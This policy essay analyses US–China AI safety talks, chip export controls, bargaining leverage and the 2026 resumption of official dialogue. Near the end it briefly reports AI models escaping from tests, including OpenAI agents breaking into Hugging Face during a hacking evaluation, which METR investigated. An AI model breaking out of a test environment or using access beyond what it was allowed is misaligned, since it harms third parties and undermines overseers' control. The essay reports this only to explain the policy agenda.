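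Beijing saw the danger of depending on American chips. Lutnick's "addicted" remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20 and to use domestic chips or older hardware. A few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The word was especially offensive because of British opium sales to China in the nineteenth century, but Beijing would probably have resisted anyway. The research firm Rhodium Group argued in *Back to the Future* that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. When the H200 became available, Chinese leaders again held back from buying.

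Critics thought Washington was giving things away. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* listed the chip sales with other concessions, including a halt to arms sales to Taiwan, and described a pattern of "giving by Washington and tough responses from Beijing". In October 2025, two months after the H20 deal, China announced broad controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which American manufacturers and the Pentagon need.

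Those controls did get results. Under a truce agreed the same month, both governments lowered tariffs and export restrictions, and Washington suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. This is the best evidence that technology restrictions can win a concession from China. But the two sides' restrictions largely cancelled out. Washington regained access to minerals that it had lost partly because of the chip contest, and China made no promise about AI.

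China has leverage of this kind too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that the American chip companies Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue in China than at home. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. That month, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip rules (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). If Washington threatens tighter controls to win a safety commitment, it has to expect Beijing to make threats in return.

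The sales may also have made it harder to agree on a trade of chips for safety commitments. Chatham House, the London think tank, warned in *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) that a 15 per cent levy would do nothing for American security and would undermine the claim that the controls were necessary. A government that takes money for chips it had called a threat shows that it loses less by giving them up than it had claimed. In the invented bargain, that means an American cost below 8, which ought to make a deal easier. But Beijing also learns that it can get chips without making any safety commitments. Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale in China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA. Chinese leaders would have little reason to make safety commitments in exchange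 for something they expect to get by waiting.

### What the American lead has done

Bessent's claim that the American lead made talks possible fits the record poorly. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little and no second round followed. By September 2026, according to The Business Times, Chinese firms were "fast narrowing the gap", and the two governments were agreeing on how a new dialogue would work. McGuire writes that China has "long sought" a dialogue on AI safety, hoping to get more American technology. If so, Beijing did not need pressure to attend, and the harder task is to get it to commit to anything.

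The lead may instead have made the Trump administration more willing to talk. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and a government confident of its position may find it easier to share methods for doing so. This version of the claim is plausible, but it concerns American caution, which Washington could have overcome without the controls.

Amodei's argument for a lead is harder to test, because the public might never see the caution that a lead allowed. The size of the lead matters a great deal. McGuire puts it at eight months and says that AI models double in capability every four months, although that depends on how one measures capability. On his figures, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a fourfold difference in capability, and a 24-month lead would be six doublings, or a 64-fold difference. If the United States paused for six months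 while China carried on, an eight-month lead would shrink to two months and a 24-month lead to 18.

Chip access probably does affect that number. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva and was by then speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls even more important. He and Chhabra have a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, but their claim about compute is widely shared, and critics of the controls concede part of it.

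Washington might not use a lead in AI to work on safety. In September 2026 Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was using the lead as a reason not to slow down. His administration has taken some action, setting up a framework for working with AI companies on the risks of their models, which MacCarthy and Schonander welcome. But a lead gives more time for safety work only if the government or the industry wants to use it that way, and the chip controls cannot make them want to.

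Critics also doubt that the lead would be safe to hold. The Cairo Review essay warns that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding. It raises the possibility of attacks on data centres or Chinese action against Taiwan, where the factories that supply the American companies are. It also criticises the hope in Amodei's 2024 essay of isolating adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". McGuire would answer that a stronger United States could deter such moves. Nobody can settle this from experience, but a strategy that depends on making China afraid should account for the risk that a frightened government will act rashly.

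### Do the controls lose their value?

The chip controls give Washington leverage only to the extent that Beijing would make concessions to have them eased. An April 2026 comment from Chatham House, also published by Wired-Gov, gave three reasons to think that Washington overrates this leverage. Smugglers reportedly get around the controls through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data (material produced by AI systems). And countries gain from spreading AI through their economies as well as from building the best model, so a smaller model may be enough.

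McGuire replies that the gaps are a policy choice, since Washington could stop smuggling, cloud access and sales of chip-making technology. He estimates that China will make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and adds that Chinese companies and leaders repeatedly name the controls as their biggest constraint. Chatham House itself accepts evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek's success showed that a developer can cope with a shortage of chips, but not that Chinese developers would turn down more. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

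Chatham House proposes adding other controls, such as limits on the computing power available for training and checks on who uses the most advanced systems through the cloud. These might make the pressure harder to evade, but they would also give Beijing more to object to. Chatham House presents them as a way to govern AI and does not claim they would bring China to an agreement.

The longer-term worry is that the controls will erode Washington's leverage by pushing China to make its own chips and equipment. Rhodium Group thinks the 2022 controls greatly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance. In the CSIS podcast episode *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, McGuire discussed reports of a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, the kind that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. A prototype is usually far from mass production.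 In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire disputed Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, arguing that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

If McGuire's 2 per cent is roughly right, the leverage will last for some years but shrink over time. Suppose that lifting the controls is worth 10 to China today and that this falls by 2 a year as Chinese factories improve. After three years it would be worth 4, no more than China would give up by making the safety commitments, so China would no longer gain from the deal. This is a reason to bargain early, and it counts against both McGuire's plan to build up pressure first and keeping the controls until Beijing takes AI risk more seriously.

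### Would China negotiate from behind?

Kimmel doubts that pressure would bring China to accept limits. He writes that China appears to be "racing for nuclear parity, rather than negotiate controls from 'behind'", and he considers this the closer parallel to AI. The United States has had many more nuclear warheads than China since China's first test in 1964, yet that lead has never persuaded Beijing to limit its arsenal. On this view, a wider gap in AI would make Chinese leaders hurry to close it.

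McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, describes China's attitude in much the same way. He notes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that Beijing will negotiate seriously only when it has lost hope of catching up.

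The best reply to Kimmel is that nuclear weapons may be a special case. A country with a few hundred warheads can deter one with thousands, so China could tolerate being behind. An American AI system that could disable Chinese defences or find every hole in Chinese software might be much harder to tolerate. But McGuire's strategy has to convince Chinese leaders both that they can't catch up and that America will keep its side of a deal once they have stopped trying. Every tightening of the controls that helps with the first makes the second less believable. The strategy could also make Washington less willing to accept a deal, since holding both countries to the same limits would require America to give up more if its lead were larger.

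Even from behind, China might still negotiate on topics that wouldn't lock in its disadvantage. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues or AI safety to rate twelve topics for official talks by importance and likelihood of progress. The sample is small and comes mostly from his own contacts. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The four topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were weapons that AI might help people build, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

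Both governments have their own reasons to want progress on those subjects, so Washington would not need to offer chips in exchange for China's agreement. Leverage would matter for commitments that require China to give something up. Kimmel's example is Plan A, a proposal from AI safety circles in which both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see such a plan as a hidden way to contain its rise.

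## Why did official talks resume in 2026 with chip controls still in place?

In May 2026 China agreed to resume official talks on AI, although Washington had not lifted its chip controls. Washington also issued a new restriction three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. If the controls alone had been enough to prevent talks, China would not have agreed to them while the controls remained. The events of 2026 are therefore the nearest thing to a test of the charge against AI safety advocates, though a rough one, because much else had changed since the Geneva talks.

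### What the three summits agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former American officials' view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. These officials used security as a reason to talk. Critics who think security framing harms dialogue have to account for cases like this one, although a Chinese official who read this reasoning might have become more guarded.

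The talks began about four months after the Beijing summit, compared with six months between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Four days later he met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) carries Bessent's account of the meeting.

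China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's summary covers tariffs, planned councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, and has one sentence on AI. Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, covering the same briefing, named He and Bessent as the two leads.

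Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

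The agreement did not settle whose approach to AI governance the dialogue would follow. On 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism looked closer to Washington's narrower interest in safety and warnings than to the broad international cooperation on AI that China had always wanted. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Xinhua quotes him as adding that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the government dialogue, which he linked to a stable relationship between the two countries.

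Jeffrey Prescott, who served in the Biden administration, criticised the September summit for achieving too little. He has a point, since the governments committed to further meetings and a way of contacting each other, but to nothing that would limit either side's AI. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that this was because time had been very short, and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. September was still a modest advance on the 2024 Geneva talks, which ended with no incident channel and no date for a second meeting.

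At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the presidents promised, in general terms, greater cooperation on AI and drug controls and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the Chinese readout summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had not yet published its own account. Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement issued after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

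The understanding covers more than the Lima statement of November 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but both governments included Biden and Xi's Lima commitment in their readouts. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide which military operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

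### The round planned for November

Bessent described the purpose of the next round to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

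Yuyuan Tantian published a Chinese list of aims soon after the September talks, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn reposted in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two governments should:

- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one of them fails to report;
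- place AI governance within wider exchanges in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

Much of this is close to what AI safety advocates have asked for. In late August, the account had warned that safety talks might become another way to contain China, but it now reported that people involved in US–China work on AI were more optimistic than a few months earlier. One of them, California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could try out cooperation first if the federal government moved slowly.

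The American and Chinese lists both cover how to judge a model's dangers. Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Chinese-language article published in the magazine Caixin on 24 November, that the talks should next turn to what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's interest in testing. The main difference is that the Chinese side wants to bring in other countries, and Bessent's remarks include nothing similar.

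The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the round would take place on 27 November. It said officials were preparing the meeting within the trade consultation mechanism and had discussed the agenda, participants and topics several times, in person and online. Whether the delegates met that day, who they were and what they agreed remain unconfirmed, so the evidence about the revived dialogue consists of one session in New York and plans for another.

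### How the talks survived the year's quarrels

The talks went ahead while US–China relations over AI were bad. Foreign users briefly lost access to Anthropic's models in June. American accusations of distillation and Chinese criticism of Amodei's essay followed in September. He Lifeng still met Bessent on 20 September.

The first official AI dialogue in more than two years took place eight days after a prominent safety advocate described a Chinese lead in AI as a danger. This timing counts against the claim that security rhetoric stops governments from talking. The rhetoric did not delay the session, though it could have made it less frank.

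The chip rule of 16 November was a tougher test because it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. According to The Straits Times, the departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft the latest restrictions. Bessent was leading the American side of the AI dialogue while his department worked on the controls. Tarun Chhabra had held the same two roles in Geneva. If this overlap were enough to spoil a dialogue, Beijing had as much reason to withdraw in 2026 as in 2024.

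Beijing threatened countermeasures, and an obvious one was to reinstate its export ban on critical minerals, which it had suspended only until late November. Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times. He told Trump that disagreements they could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating".

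Lower-level meetings also continued. American and Chinese naval officers held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026), and the two countries' agriculture officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). In 2022 Beijing cancelled meetings under the same maritime agreement as the Shanghai talks to punish Washington for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In the week after the chip rule, it reportedly cancelled nothing, and it treated the rule as something to bargain over.

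Beijing could care about the rule and still respond with restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials attributed the new restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said, and China had to stop the "spiral" of further controls. If she is right, the chip controls gave Beijing a reason to attend the summit. But a government that attends to prevent more controls may have little to say about AI risk, so its attendance is weak evidence of a healthy dialogue.

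Each side also has reason to fear a breakdown in relations. Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, argues that the United States dominates advanced chip design and China dominates the processing of critical minerals, and that if either country fully used its advantage, it would invite a devastating response. His argument is about trade and technology in general, but it also applies to the AI dialogue because the same officials negotiate over all of it. Chinese leaders had good reason not to disrupt the relationship over a single rule, however much they disliked it.

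### What had changed since Geneva

At least five things changed between the Geneva meeting and the New York session, and each could have helped restart the talks.

| Change | When | How it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese institutions did more work on AI safety | From mid-2024 | More Chinese experts and officials had something to discuss |
| Washington allowed sales of better chips | August 2025 and January 2026 | It eased one of Beijing's grievances |
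| The two governments agreed a trade truce | Autumn 2025, since extended to 10 January 2027 | It gave officials regular meetings to which they could add AI |
| Trump wanted a stable relationship with Xi | By spring 2026 | He had the authority to reopen the channel |
| AI systems became more dangerous and escaped from tests | Mainly 2026 | The two governments had real accidents to discuss |

The most serious known escapes by AI models came too late to explain the decision to talk. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated the best-known case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier. The incident channel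 followed in September, however, and Yuyuan Tantian mentioned escaped models when explaining why the channel was necessary. The danger from AI therefore explains the governments' choice of topics better than their decision to resume talks.

More powerful models may still have been a factor in May, since Anthropic had by then judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. But Trump did not come to support regulation. At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good" and said people had to be careful with it, and according to VOA he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A president with those views can accept a telephone line and an exchange of testing methods more easily than a pause in development.

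The change most relevant to the charge is the easing of the chip controls. Washington relaxed its rules on H200-class chips in January 2026, and Beijing agreed to talks four months later, as one would expect if the controls had damaged the dialogue. But Washington had also let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 in August 2025, and no AI talks followed for nine months. Bessent complained in November of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200, which he attributed to their efforts to build their own chips. The easing might still have mattered as a sign of goodwill, but no Chinese official is known to have given it as a reason for resuming the talks.

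Chinese work on AI safety grew steadily over the whole period, so it cannot easily explain why talks restarted in one particular month. The China AI Safety and Development Association already existed in February 2025, when the official channel had recently lapsed, but did not revive it. But such institutions probably made the November agenda possible. Chinese researchers had been working on the questions Yuyuan Tantian raised about grading risks and reporting accidents, which few people in China had taken up when the delegates met in Geneva.

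Trump's role is hard to separate from the truce. He was president during the sixteen months when no official channel existed, so his presence alone cannot explain the restart. His wish for good relations with Xi probably explains much of it, and that wish grew together with the trade negotiations. The presidents met three times between May and November and planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their meetings also produced a Board of Trade and a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of imports. Officials looking for further results could easily add an AI dialogue.

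The trade truce seems to have mainly affected the form of the talks. The Geneva talks were not part of a regular series of meetings, but in 2026 the two governments added AI to a series of trade talks that had already met seven times, which let them hold a first session before their presidents formally announced the dialogue. Military contacts also became more active, with officers from both countries meeting in Hawaii in May, in Washington in early November, and in Shanghai. The AI talks resumed as relations improved more generally, which suggests that poor relations overall were also a large part of the reason for their long absence.

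### Why one case cannot isolate the effect of the controls

Comparing 2024 with 2026 cannot show how much the chip controls harmed the official dialogue, because Washington restricted chips in both years. A researcher would need two otherwise similar periods, one with controls and one without. Suppose the dialogue scored 2 out of 10 in 2024 and 5 in 2026. If the controls did no harm, other conditions must have improved from 2 to 5. The scores would be the same if the controls lowered both by 4 points and other conditions improved from 6 to 9. In that case, the dialogue could have reached 9 in 2026 without the controls.

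The controls also changed in opposite directions, since Washington relaxed them for chips such as the H200 and later tightened them for rented computing power. By November 2026, China could buy better American chips than in May 2024 but had just lost some access to chips in other countries, so nobody can say with confidence whether Chinese officials felt more or less restricted.

Official talks resumed while chip controls were still in place, which disproves the claim that such controls always prevent official dialogue on AI. The controls may still have made the talks later, rarer or less frank than they would otherwise have been.

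The days around 16 November allow something closer to a proper comparison, because less else changes in a week than in two years. Washington tightened the controls, and the scheduled meetings went ahead. This is the best evidence in the record that a new restriction does not by itself end a dialogue that both presidents support. However, Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which gave Beijing another reason to make the most of its relationship with Trump. The controls could also have damaged the talks without any meeting being cancelled, for example if a delegation attended but described its country's accidents only in vague terms.

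The incident channel should eventually give better evidence. If a model escapes from a Chinese laboratory and Chinese officials report it promptly, with enough detail for Americans to recognise the same fault in their own systems, the suspicion created by the controls can't be very damaging. If they keep quiet, they might fear that Washington would use the information to justify new restrictions, but they might equally be embarrassed or slowed by bureaucracy. American silence about an escape from an American laboratory would be just as informative, since no American company is under Chinese chip controls.

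### Keeping chips in the economic channel

Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University propose protecting talks on AI risk by leaving chips to trade negotiators. They draw on the Geneva talks, where the two sides had different aims. If Chinese negotiators can raise chips in another meeting, they have less reason to spend the AI meeting on them, and the Americans do not have to begin by refusing Chinese requests about chips. Sun's support matters because Beijing would see a separation that only Americans wanted as a way to avoid its main complaint.

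The proposal would not change the minds of Chinese officials who think American talk of safety serves to contain their country, whichever talks cover chips. Xiao Qian had asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington issued the remote-access rule eleven days before the reported date of the November round.

Kimmel's survey gives some idea of what talks on risk alone might achieve. The seven former American officials expected progress on two topics, nuclear risk and repairing open-source software. Neither is on Yuyuan Tantian's list for November, though the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is close to the first. The answers are a rough guide at best, because one different answer would change a percentage by about 14 points, and former American officials know more about what Washington would accept than about what Beijing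 would. They also answered before the Shenzhen summit.

Singer and the others proposed sending the chip dispute to the economic channel and keeping AI risk out of that channel. The two governments have adopted only half of this proposal. They kept export controls off the AI agenda in September, but they held the AI talks inside the trade negotiations, under the same two leaders. In China, the Commerce Ministry both announced the AI dialogue and threatened countermeasures over chips.

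That arrangement has given the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings. Bessent and He are at least counterparts, unlike the heads of the delegations in Geneva, although neither is an expert on AI. It also ties the dialogue to trade deadlines unrelated to AI risk. George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, so officials in a hurry for results may neglect the harder subjects. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, soon after a new Congress takes office. According to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, Democrats intend to press for stricter chip controls in that Congress. If the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue has no separate channel to continue in.
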